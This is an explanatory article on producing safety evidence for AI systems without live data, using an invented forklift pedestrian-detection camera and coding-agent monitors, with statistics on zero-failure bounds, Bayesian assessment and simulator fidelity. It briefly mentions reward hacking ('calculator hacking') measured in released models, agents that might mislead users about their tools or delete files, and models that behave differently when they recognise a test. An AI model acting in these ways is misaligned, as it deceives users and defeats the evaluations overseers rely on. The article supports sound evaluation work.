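# Testing AI safety systems without live operational data: realistic test environments and field trials

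## What is being tested and why live data is missing

An AI safety system is an AI system that is meant to prevent harm or could cause harm if it failed. Buyers, regulators and developers want to know how well such a system works before they rely on it. The obvious evidence would be operational data, meaning records of the system working in its real setting with real users and hazards. Often no such data exists, so researchers have to produce evidence in test halls, simulated workplaces, replays of past use and supervised trials.

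An invented example is a camera system that stops a forklift when a person steps into its path. A human drives the truck. The camera films the floor ahead, software determines whether a shape in the picture is a person, and a controller applies the brakes if that person is too close. The figures here are also invented. The truck travels at 3 metres per second, the camera and controller together take 0.3 seconds to react, and the brakes reduce the truck's speed by 3 metres per second every second. The truck then covers 0.9 metres before braking starts and another 1.5 metres while slowing to a stop (3² ÷ (2 × 3)). The camera system therefore has to recognise the person from at least 2.4 metres away, and a warehouse owner wants to know whether it will.

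*ADAPT* (2025) describes a real machine that works similarly, a driverless forklift for construction sites that stops when it detects an obstacle in its way instead of steering around it. Its software tracks each object, predicts where it will go, and checks that prediction against the forklift's speed, braking ability and a minimum safety distance. The engineers got both a stereo camera and a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance) to work, and judged the LiDAR safer because it has a wider field of view.

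The second case is a new chatbot or coding agent (a model that writes and runs software for a user) that a company has trained and wants to release. As OpenAI wrote in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a laboratory has to understand before release how the model is likely to behave in real use, as well as what it can do. The agent might mislead its user about which tools it ran, or delete files it should have left alone. No customer has used it yet, so there are no logs from which to measure how often it does either.

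### Two senses of "safety system"

The camera exists to prevent harm, while the coding agent exists to write code, and its developers have to show that it does so safely. European law now covers both senses of safety in one definition. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, defines a "safety component" as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers them. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency falls outside the definition unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A route planner that saves a forklift driver time would presumably be exempt, unless a fault could send the truck down a walkway.

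The legal category is narrower than the engineering problem because it covers only components, while a general chatbot is a whole product. One installation can also include safety systems in both senses. Many developers pair a coding agent with a monitor, a second AI system that reads the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. The monitor is a safety system in the same sense as the camera, and the agent is one in the other sense.

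Evidence is hard to get for both kinds of system because the claim in each case is about harm that does not happen. A month without accidents in the warehouse may mean that the camera works, or that nobody stepped in front of a truck. Similarly, a month without incidents may mean that the agent is safe, or that no user gave it a task on which it goes wrong. To tell which explanation is right, a tester needs situations in which harm was possible, which everyone involved tries to avoid. The tester has to supply the hazard for the camera, but the agent may be the hazard itself, so testing it requires ordinary work that gives it the chance to misbehave.

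### Why the records do not exist, or are out of reach

The simplest reason live data is missing is that the system has not been deployed yet. There may still be records of something similar. An AI company, for example, has the conversations people held with its previous model. It can give the new model the opening of each conversation and study the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A camera maker can mount the camera on working trucks with the stop signal disconnected and compare the stops it would have triggered with what happened. In this setup, which engineers call shadow operation, the system receives live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs.

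Borrowed records are limited because they come from an earlier system or earlier conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Department of the Air Force, treats it as certain that deployed models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. New models also bring faults that a list of the previous model's failures would not include. In GPT-5.1, for example, OpenAI's researchers found "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task).

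Serious accidents are also rare, so data on them remains scarce even after deployment. The National Safety Council counts 84 workers in the United States who died in 2024 in incidents involving forklifts, order pickers or platform trucks. It also reports far more injuries, with 25,110 cases across 2023 and 2024 that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a job transfer. But most of these injuries have little to do with a person stepping into a truck's path. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics classed 9 of the 74 forklift deaths in 2017 as pedestrian vehicular incidents. About a fifth of that year's 9,050 forklift injuries with days away from work involved pedestrians while the truck was in transport use. A single warehouse could run the invented camera for years without one serious case to learn from, and injury counts leave out near misses.

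Software has rare hazards too. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured calculator hacking at 35.2 cases per 100,000 conversation turns. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 turns would contain no cases about 70% of the time.

Testing for rare hazards requires staged events, in which testers create the hazard on purpose, for example by pushing a dummy into the truck's path. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a prompt chosen because it has provoked bad behaviour before. An afternoon with a dummy can produce more close calls than a warehouse sees in a year. These tests measure how often the camera misses someone in front of a truck, but the expected harm at a site also depends on how often people step in front of trucks. That rate has to come from another source, such as a count of crossings on ordinary site video. Similarly, hand-picked prompts can show that a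 model is capable of a failure, but they give little evidence of how often users will encounter it.

Sometimes operational records exist but testers cannot get them. Chat logs contain private information, and a warehouse operator has little reason to give a supplier footage of its near misses. Even the researchers at OpenAI used filtered ChatGPT traffic for most of their experiments. They used de-identified conversations from users who allow their data to improve models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and all traffic from the company's coding agent. Outside testers, who have less access, need either substitute data, which can be public, donated or synthetic, or an arrangement in which the owner of the records runs the test and publishes only the totals. When Williams and colleagues replaced private logs with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, their predictions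 became weaker but remained informative. The National Academies recommend synthetic data and digital twins for the related problem of real data being too scarce or too hard to collect.

Some live tests would cause harm. Nobody should ask a worker to walk in front of a moving truck to find out whether the camera detects them, or let an untested agent loose on a hospital's network to find out what damage it does. These tests need a substitute that contains the consequences, such as a dummy in a closed hall or an isolated copy of the network. If testing later moves to a real site, the system should start with restricted powers and a supervisor who can stop it.

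Fixing one of these gaps can leave another open. Replaying old conversations gets around the lack of a deployment, but only the company that holds the logs can do it. Using the dummy deals with rarity and danger, but it doesn't show how warehouse staff behave once they know a camera is there to protect them.

### Kinds of test environment

A test environment is any bounded and recorded setting, physical or software, built to produce evidence about a system. The names for the different kinds are used inconsistently; "sandbox" alone can mean a locked-down computer, a simulator or a scheme run by a regulator. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, separate the kinds by the evidence each one yields, and the table largely follows their classification.

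| Type | What it is | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks or data with a fixed scoring rule | How systems compare on one narrow ability | Safety in use, or behaviour outside the fixed tasks |
| Simulator | An artificial world that responds to what the system does | Behaviour across many repeatable variations, at low risk | That the real world would respond in the same way |
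| Testbed | Fixed equipment that serves many experiments | Repeatable results under known conditions | Results for other equipment, workloads or surroundings |
| Digital twin | A virtual copy of a particular asset, linked to it by data | Replays and what-if questions about that asset | Safety of the deployed system; the data link may also help attackers |
| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | Real devices connected to a simulated environment | Timing, integration and response to faults | Behaviour in surroundings that the simulation leaves out |
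| Cyber range | A contained network for attack and defence | How the system and its defenders respond to an attack | Physical consequences, unless the range includes the machine or a model of it |
| Field trial | A supervised test in the real setting, or with real users, under limits on what the system may do | Behaviour in real conditions, and how often a supervisor has to step in | The response to hazards that never came up during the trial |

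The invented camera shows why the differences matter. A benchmark of warehouse photographs gives it a point for each person it finds, regardless of how long it takes, so even a perfect score can hide a slow reaction. A simulator includes the moving truck and the walking person, but the programmer sets the reaction time, say to 0.3 seconds. Testers discover that the controller is slow under load, and that the true figure is 0.6 seconds, only when they put the real camera and controller on a hardware-in-the-loop rig. With the longer delay, the truck travels 0.9 metres further before it brakes, so the camera needs 3.3 metres of warning instead of 2.4.

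Benchmarks deserve particular caution because people rely on them heavily. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that companies and governments base consequential release decisions partly on benchmarks and similar evaluations, although these fail to capture risks from new domains and novel tasks. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they score a system's output but ignore how people interpret it or act on it. They want more testing *in vitro* (in a laboratory) and *in situ* (where the system is used) alongside testing *in silico* (by computation alone). That seems right for a forklift camera, because a driver who gets ten false stops in a morning may tape over the lens, and testing the camera on photographs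 will not predict that.

Developers usually test in several of these environments, starting on a computer and moving towards the real site. The results become evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

### Three ways a test can mislead

Whatever the environment, somebody has to get from the test result to a deployment claim, the statement about real use that the evidence should support. Validity is the general name for whether that step holds up. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, borrows its account of validity from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. Three of their kinds apply well beyond such experiments. (A fourth, statistical conclusion validity, concerns whether the numbers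 are strong enough to carry the conclusion.)

**Construct validity** is the extent to which a test measures what its users say it measures. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, uses two dark cylinders to represent a standing and a lying person. The cylinders reflect only 2 to 6 per cent of the light that falls on them, which makes them a sensible hard case for a laser scanner because it relies on reflected light. The invented camera, however, has learned to recognise people by their shape. If it ignores a cylinder, it may be working correctly, and if it stops for one, it may be stopping for every drum and bollard in the building. Neither result is much evidence of how it detects people. Scoring can go wrong in the same way. Singh and colleagues point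 out that a detector checked only against its own labels can show perfect agreement while it misses unsafe states.

A test has **internal validity** if the tester has correctly identified what caused the result. Suppose the truck stops short of the dummy in 49 of 50 runs, and the maker credits the camera. But the driver knew a dummy was coming and braked early in most of those runs, so the maker's explanation is wrong. A log of whether the pedal's or the camera's signal reached the brakes first would show what caused each stop.

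**External validity** is the extent to which a finding holds for other people, places and conditions. Memmesheimer and colleagues, who tested robots in parks, pedestrian underpasses and a library, observe that industrial test methods rest on an unstated assumption that the person in the way is one healthy adult of working age who has been introduced to the risks of the workplace. Suppose the invented camera passes every trial with such people and the maker then sells it to a builders' merchant, where customers walk among the trucks with their children. A child is shorter than anyone in the test and may run, so the trials, though sound, don't show that the camera will work there.

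Improving one kind of validity can reduce another. To stop the driver from braking early, the tester could tell the driver to keep a foot on the accelerator until the truck halts. The camera would then be responsible for every stop. But no driver in a real warehouse behaves like that, so the owner would still not know how the camera and an ordinary driver perform together.

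## Stating the safety claim and working out how much evidence it needs

The warehouse owner wants to know whether the camera will stop a truck before it hits someone. No test can answer that question because it doesn't specify which trucks, which people, what lighting or how many misses the owner would accept. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, point out that claims such as "the system is adequately safe" are usually too vague for evidence to support or refute. They break such a claim into narrower ones that evidence can test, and require a reason to believe that the narrow claims together establish the broad one.

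### What a testable claim contains

Singh and colleagues propose a claim in two parts. The first part records that the system had property P in the scenarios the testers ran, along with the test environment, assumptions, interventions, measurement method and uncertainty. The second part is the deployment claim D, which the test supports only as far as the assumptions justify it.

In an invented trial of the forklift camera, ten people walk across a truck's route 30 times each, with a low steel barrier between them and the truck. The camera passes a crossing if it sends the stop signal early enough for the truck to halt short of the walker. It passes all 300. The table shows the claim beside a similar invented one for a monitor that watches a coding agent.

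| Part of the claim | Forklift camera | Monitor for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| System | One camera, controller and truck model, with the software version fixed | One monitor model, with its instructions and blocking threshold fixed |
| Operating conditions | Dry, lit indoor aisles; speeds up to 3 metres per second; adults on foot | Ordinary programming tasks on a company's own code |
| Property measured (P) | Stop signal sent in time in 300 of 300 staged crossings | 300 of 300 staged attempts to delete files outside the project blocked |
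| Uncertainty | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
| Deployment claim (D) | In this warehouse, the camera misses fewer than 1 in 100 people who step into a truck's path | In this company, the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 such deletions |

Singh and colleagues sort the assumptions between P and D into six groups. For the camera, fidelity means the light in the hall resembles the light in the warehouse, and coverage means the crossings include the ways people really step out. Observability means the instruments would have caught a late signal. Containment covers the barrier, transfer covers the step from the hall to the aisles, and governance covers who reviews the records. The weakest necessary support limits how strong the deployment claim can be.

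Writing the assumptions down lets the owner match a later failure to the assumption it disproves. For example, if the camera misses a worker carrying a large sheet of cardboard, the coverage assumption was wrong, and the owner knows that another thousand crossings like those already tested would not have helped.

The claim also needs a unit that suits the system. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) recommend the probability of failure on demand for a system that acts only when something else has become dangerous, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. They recommend a failure rate for a system that controls a dangerous process all the time. The camera is like the shutdown system, so its miss rate is a proportion of crossings. An autopilot that steered the truck would need a failure rate per hour.

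### Splitting the risk into three factors

A miss rate of 1 in 100 may be excellent or terrible, depending on how often people step in front of trucks and what happens when the camera misses them. The expected harm is a product:

injuries per year = crossings per year × probability of a miss × probability that a miss injures someone

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula, but splits the last factor into the chance of a collision and the chance that the collision injures someone. The framework supported the regulatory approval of a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The paper also uses the formula in reverse, to calculate the allowable failure rate from an acceptable level of harm.

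Suppose people in the invented warehouse step into a truck's path 100 times a year, and only one miss in ten injures someone, because the driver usually brakes or the person jumps clear. If the owner accepts at most one injury in ten years, or 0.1 a year, the camera can miss at most 0.1 ÷ (100 × 0.1), or 1%, of crossings, which is the figure in the deployment claim.

The staged crossings measure only the second factor, the miss rate. Site video can supply the first, and Werling and colleagues use accident statistics and crash simulations for the third. An error in either of these affects the final answer as much as an error in the miss rate. For example, if people step out 300 times a year instead of 100, there will be three times as many injuries with the same camera.

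Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when one condition affects several factors at once, as Werling and colleagues warn. Suppose 20 of the 100 yearly crossings happen in a dim loading bay, where the camera misses 4% of people and a miss leads to an injury 30% of the time, because the driver cannot see them either. Elsewhere, the camera misses 0.25% of people and a miss leads to an injury 5% of the time. Averaged over all crossings, the miss rate is still 1% and the injury probability is still 10%, so multiplying the averages gives 0.1 injuries a year. Calculating the injuries for each place and adding them gives 0.25. The owner should split the claim by place, and the testers should stage enough crossings in dim light to support the figure for the bay.

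### What a clean run of tests can show

The camera missed nobody in 300 crossings, but its true miss rate need not be zero. Call that rate p, and suppose for now that the result of one crossing tells us nothing about the next. The chance of getting through n crossings without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

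The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. For 300 crossings it is about 1%, just enough to support the owner's claim. The result means that a camera with a miss rate above the limit would have failed this test at least 95% of the time, not that the camera has a 95% chance of being good enough.

One miss in 300 crossings raises the limit to about 1.6%, and a tester who wants to allow for one miss and still show 1% needs 473 crossings. The tester has to choose the number in advance, because adding crossings whenever the result disappoints gives the system extra chances to pass, and the 5% no longer holds.

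The same arithmetic applies to software. To show with 95% confidence that calculator hacking is rarer in a new model than it was in GPT-5.4 after release, a laboratory would need about 8,500 independent conversation turns with no cases.

### Why 300 crossings may count as 77

The crossings in the invented trial are not independent. Ten people made them, and if the camera has trouble with one person's dark coat or short stature, it will have trouble on many of that person's 30 crossings. Statisticians describe this with a correlation between results from the same person, and correct for it with the design effect, the factor by which clustering shrinks the useful sample:

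design effect = 1 + (crossings per person − 1) × correlation

With 30 crossings each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 300 crossings then count as about 300 ÷ 3.9, or 77, independent ones. Although the camera missed none of them, the upper limit on the miss rate is now about 3.8% instead of 1%. At that miss rate the owner should expect 0.38 injuries a year, or about one every two and a half years, so the trial no longer supports the claim.

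More crossings by the same ten people would barely help. However many times they cross, they provide no more evidence than 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 independent crossings would, so the limit can't fall below about 3%. With the same total of 300 crossings, thirty people crossing ten times each would lower the limit to 1.9%, and 300 people crossing once each would return it to the original 1%. Chatbot testers face the same problem when they write ten prompts and have a model paraphrase each one 30 times.

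The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a trial without misses cannot check it because there are no misses to examine for clustering. An alternative is to record how far away the camera first recognised each person. That distance varies even when every crossing passes, so it shows whether some people are consistently harder to see. If the correlation were 1, the whole trial would count as only ten crossings, with a limit of 26%.

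### False alarms need hours

A camera that stopped the truck every few seconds would probably pass all 300 crossings, so the claim also needs a figure for false stops per hour. Staged crossings can't provide that figure, because false stops come from hanging plastic, reflections and badly stacked pallets, which a truck encounters over hours of ordinary driving.

The rule of three also applies to hourly rates: if the truck drives for T hours without a false stop, the 95% upper limit on the false-stop rate is about 3/T per hour. An owner who will accept one false stop in a 40-hour week therefore needs 120 hours without one. If 12 false stops occur in those 120 hours, the best estimate is one every ten hours, and the upper limit is about one every six.

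The assessor still has to decide which stops were false. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses this problem for a monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the model used. Shadow operation avoids much of this difficulty, because the truck carries on and the video shows whether anyone was there.

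### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

A limit of 1% takes 300 independent crossings, and each tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as many. For the most demanding systems, the amount of testing becomes impractical. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of a requirement that critical equipment on civil airliners cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They considered an observer who knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. To have even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must already have seen the system run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

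Finding and fixing faults does not close the gap. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later fixes remove rarer faults and improve reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would give confidence that it had not.

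In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

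The argument depends on the size of the target. Kalra and Paddock note that a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate acceptable rates of injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from their original article. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheap computing had since made very long simulated tests possible, but this left doubt about whether the simulator and the program that scores the results were correct. If a simulator draws every worker in a bright vest, the warehouse owner would learn little from a million simulated crossings about how the system handles workers in dark coats.

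### Bringing in what is already known

The zero-failure bound is the same for a camera from an experienced maker as for one built last week. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability for each possible miss rate before the test, and updates it with the results. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on which prior the assessor picked.

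In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its engineering target. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after the test.

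Applied to the forklift camera, suppose the maker designed it to miss at most 0.1% of people, and the assessor is 90% confident before the trial that it does. The owner needs to know only that the miss rate is below 1%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at 0.1%, the worst rate that still meets the target. It puts the remaining 10% just above 1%, where the camera breaks the owner's claim but has the best chance of passing the test anyway. After n clean crossings, the confidence that the claim is true is at least

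0.9 × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 83 independent crossings, compared with about 300 under the zero-failure bound. If the assessor starts with 50% confidence, it takes 326 crossings, and with 10% it takes 569. So the method reduces the testing needed only when the assessor already has good evidence.

The pattern is the same for cars. When Zhao and colleagues started with 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, they needed 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. When they started with 10% confidence, they needed 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

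The argument then depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it, with some caution, on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. If all n earlier attempts succeeded and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), according to a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's article. To reach 90%, a maker would need eight earlier cameras that all met their targets, and the ninth would have to resemble them. Few makers of new AI systems have such a record, and confidence in their own product can't replace it.

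Evidence about a system also counts for less once the system changes. Zhao and colleagues imagined a car that had driven 69 million miles without a death and then moved to a new city or received new software. If the assessor is certain that the change made nothing worse, the car needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That is more than the original requirement, because the strong belief about the old system no longer applies directly to the new one. This may be the paper's most inconvenient result for AI developers, since they change their models often.

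Recent research has made the method more flexible but has also found new ways it can go wrong. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) deals with correlated tests, such as repeated crossings by the same person. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) bounds a different quantity, the chance that the system gets through a given number of future uses without failing. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the cautious answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

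Salako and Muhammad found that counting misses and false alarms together can make an assessment too optimistic, even if the assessor tries to be cautious. They considered a monitor that had run without failure long enough to reach 95% confidence and then failed once. An assessor who knew only that it had failed could restore the lost confidence with a finite number of further failure-free decisions, but one who knew whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm might never restore it. This is because the second assessor's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor practically never fails in that particular way, in which case even one such failure proves the monitor is bad. To avoid this problem, the assessor needs separate evidence of a realistic minimum rate for each kind of failure. For the warehouse, this is another reason to log misses and false stops separately, starting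 on the first day.

Bayesian methods give a tester a disciplined way to count knowledge from outside the test, but they do not create evidence. If that outside knowledge is limited, the conservative version of these methods requires more testing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce test driving, concludes that choosing Bayesian methods does not by itself justify driving fewer miles.

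### Concentrating tests on the hazard

The other reply to Littlewood and Strigini is to stage the hazard instead of waiting for it. By observation alone, the warehouse owner would need about 30 years without an injury to show fewer than 0.1 injuries a year. Even waiting for 300 natural crossings would take three years, whereas staging them takes days. But the staged crossings have to resemble the natural ones, or the testers have to reweight them to match.

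Developers of self-driving cars do something similar in simulation, sampling dangerous situations more often than they occur in normal traffic. Salako and Muhammad report criticism that this kind of scenario testing needs firmer statistics on when to stop testing, how much risk remains and how faithful the simulator is.

Werling and colleagues test the parts of a system separately. They use the term "approval trap" for trying to prove a finished car safe only by driving it. In their example, a camera, a laser scanner and a radar watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If they fail independently, the combined system misses about 1.1 in 100,000. It would take about 100,000 successful stops to show this by testing the whole car, so testing the sensors separately cuts the number of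 encounters needed by a factor of 100.

That result depends mostly on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that separately built versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose one encounter in 10,000, perhaps with a person half hidden in heavy steam, makes two of the three sensors fail together. The system would then miss about ten times as many people as the calculation predicts, and a sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case.

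## Choosing where to test

The warehouse owner needs about 300 independent crossings to support the 1% claim, and 120 hours of driving to check the rate of false stops. The testers could collect this evidence in a simulator, in a hired hall or in the warehouse itself. Simulated crossings cost almost nothing, but they test the system only on computer-generated people. Testing in the warehouse involves real people, who could get hurt.

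### The usual sequence

Engineers usually start with recordings and work towards real use, dropping a simplifying assumption at each step. The table lists the six stages that Singh and colleagues describe and the closed facility, which Bloomfield and colleagues include in their comparison of simulated and real trials.

| Stage | Assumption it removes | Danger or cost it adds | What it still cannot show |
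|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | That the system copes with inputs its developers did not train it on | Labelling work; privacy of the people recorded | What happens after the system acts |
| Simulation | That the system's actions do not change what it sees next | Errors in the model of the world | Whether real scenes and machines behave like the simulated ones |
| Production software in simulation | That the finished software behaves like the development version | Integration work; test software may reach live networks | Timing on the real device |
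| Real hardware in simulation | That the devices respond as quickly as their specifications promise | Damage to equipment or injury to people near it | The response to real surroundings |
| Closed facility | That real light, floors and bodies resemble the simulated ones | Hire of site and staff; fewer runs | Hazards nobody thought of staging; how staff behave on an ordinary day |
| Supervised field trial | That the real site and its users resemble those in the tests | Harm to bystanders; loss of privacy | Rare hazards; behaviour once the supervisor leaves |
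| Monitored use | That conditions stay as they were during the trial | Constant data collection; reliance on quick repairs | Whether the next version will be safe |

In a simulation, unlike a recording, the safety system's decisions affect what happens next. If the forklift camera triggers a stop two seconds into an old video, the forklift in the video keeps moving, and every later frame shows a situation that braking would have prevented. A simulator slows the forklift and redraws the scene. Testers can then see whether the forklift stops short of the pedestrian, or whether it brakes, the camera loses the pedestrian and the forklift sets off again.

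Installing the production software in a simulator still leaves its timing on the real device uncertain. Singh and colleagues note that timings from the simulator's computer do not establish how the embedded device will behave when other tasks interrupt it or when it slows itself down. A rig with the real controller shows how the device behaves in those conditions, but its commands can move machinery, so a late message that would only have corrupted a simulated position can reach a powered motor.

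Both the earlier and later stages are needed. Testers cannot recover a software timing fault from a field trial if nobody logged it, and they need a real relay to measure how quickly it responds, however many simulations they run.

Software agents go through a similar sequence. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend starting with replays of known failures, then using mock websites and documents with planted hazards. The agent next works with an isolated copy of its tools, where an attempt to delete records or transfer money has no real effect, and testers deliberately attack it. It receives live work only after these stages, first in shadow operation and later with a small share of users and a quick way to withdraw it. The isolated copy serves much the same purpose as a closed hall, because the agent makes real attempts to act but the consequences are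 contained.

### What realism costs

Suppose the camera misses a walker. In a simulator, the testers can rerun the same crossing, changing only the coat and then only the light, until they find the cause. They also know exactly where the walker was at every instant, because the program sets the walker's position. In a hall, the walker's path will differ slightly the second time, and the testers need separate instruments to record it. In the warehouse, they may have one blurred video and no way to repeat the event.

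The comparison by Bloomfield and colleagues follows the same pattern. Virtual tests let testers control conditions, repeat results reliably and monitor every part of the system, but the inputs are unrealistic. A test track provides real inputs, including unplanned events, but makes it much harder to repeat a result or trace a fault. Real-world trials have the same drawbacks, and they also give testers no control over the environment and put other people at more risk.

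More realistic tests are also slower, so testers can run fewer of them. Whether the added realism is worth it depends on what the faster tests leave out. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared two simulators on a case close to the forklift's, a self-driving car that has to brake for a pedestrian. The basic simulator gave the driving software the exact positions of obstacles and used a simplified model of the car's motion. The detailed one generated laser-scanner data, which the software had to interpret, and modelled the physics more fully. In each simulator, a search program spent three hours looking for scenarios in which the moving car came within a metre of the pedestrian.

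Over six such searches, the basic simulator averaged 663 tests and the detailed one 360. But only 17 failures found in the basic simulator also occurred in the detailed one, while searching in the detailed simulator found 76. The search program steers towards dangerous scenarios, so these figures are not failure rates. The basic simulator did even worse when another car cut in ahead, averaging over 600 tests with no confirmed failures.

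The two simulators had looked like a reasonable match beforehand, with the same result in 78.5% of the paired scenarios for this car. Most of those were scenarios the car passed in both simulators. Across all the cars and scenarios in the study, both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of cases. A high overall agreement rate can therefore hide poor agreement on the dangerous cases that a safety test is meant to find.

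Sorokin and colleagues then trained a small model to predict when the two simulators would agree, and sent only the doubtful scenarios to the detailed one. In the same three hours, this combination found an average of 247 pedestrian failures in 410 tests. It still missed some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of pedestrian scenarios that had passed in the basic simulator in the detailed one, 20% failed. Anyone who uses a basic simulator to screen scenarios should therefore recheck some of the passes as well as the failures. Because the detailed results also come from simulation, the study does not show how many more failures would appear on a real road.

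### Spending on the part that matters

A sensible rule is to make a test realistic in the channel its claim depends on and accept crude treatment elsewhere. A channel is a route by which the real world affects the result, such as sensing, timing, human behaviour or the responses of software tools. The rule follows from what Singh and colleagues call channel specificity, the principle that evidence about one channel doesn't validate another. Even if a simulator draws a robot's grip convincingly, testers still need separate evidence about the contact force.

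For the forklift camera, sensing matters most. A simulator that reports the walker's exact position leaves the camera untested, so it is a poor choice however fast it runs. The racks behind the walker need realistic shapes and shadows because these affect what the camera sees, but the simulator doesn't need to model the weight of the goods on them.

Testers can quickly find out whether a channel matters by changing it and seeing whether the verdict changes. For example, if the simulated brakes are 20% weaker than planned, the truck needs 2.8 metres to stop instead of 2.4. If the camera usually recognises people at 8 metres, the verdict stays the same and a rough model of the brakes is enough. If it usually recognises them at 2.6 metres, the verdict changes, so the testers need to measure the real brakes.

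Tech Brew's *How Waabi is combining reality and simulations to test AVs* (2025) describes how Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, drives a real truck on a closed track while a computer adds simulated hazards to what the truck's software perceives. The engine, brakes and road are real, but nobody has to stand in front of the truck. This method would suit a claim about how the forklift brakes, but it would give weaker evidence that the camera recognises people, since the people would be computer-generated.

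In tests of coding agents, the important channel is often the tools' responses. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, include its filters and any memory of earlier sessions, and faithfully reproduce external tools' outputs, all in isolation from live systems. For the claim about deletions outside the project, the folders, permissions and error messages should match the company's own. The payroll system can be a placeholder unless the agent might try to delete something there.

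The rule is hardest to apply when nobody yet knows which channel will cause trouble. In that case, testers can start with a small sample from the real setting and decide what to simplify after looking at the failures.

### What testing costs in practice

Sorokin and colleagues ran more than 27,000 simulations in about 480 hours (20 days), or about a minute per simulation, on one computer with a high-end consumer graphics card. That time doesn't include the work of connecting each driving system to two simulators and checking that both played out the same scenario.

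Physical sites cost far more per run than simulators. Mcity, a University of Michigan test track with roundabouts, bike lanes and junctions, cost $10 million to build on 32 acres, according to WardsAuto. Mcity charges members $4,506 a day for the whole track and non-members $8,652, according to the price list in its *How to schedule time on the test track*, in force since November 2025. A non-member also pays $1,760 a day for one of the site's vehicles and $163 an hour for a driver, which brings the total for an eight-hour day to $11,716. If the crew completed a staged crossing every four minutes, a plausible pace assumed for this estimate, it would complete 120 crossings at about $98 each. In the same eight hours, the detailed simulator in the pedestrian study would run roughly 950 tests on one machine.

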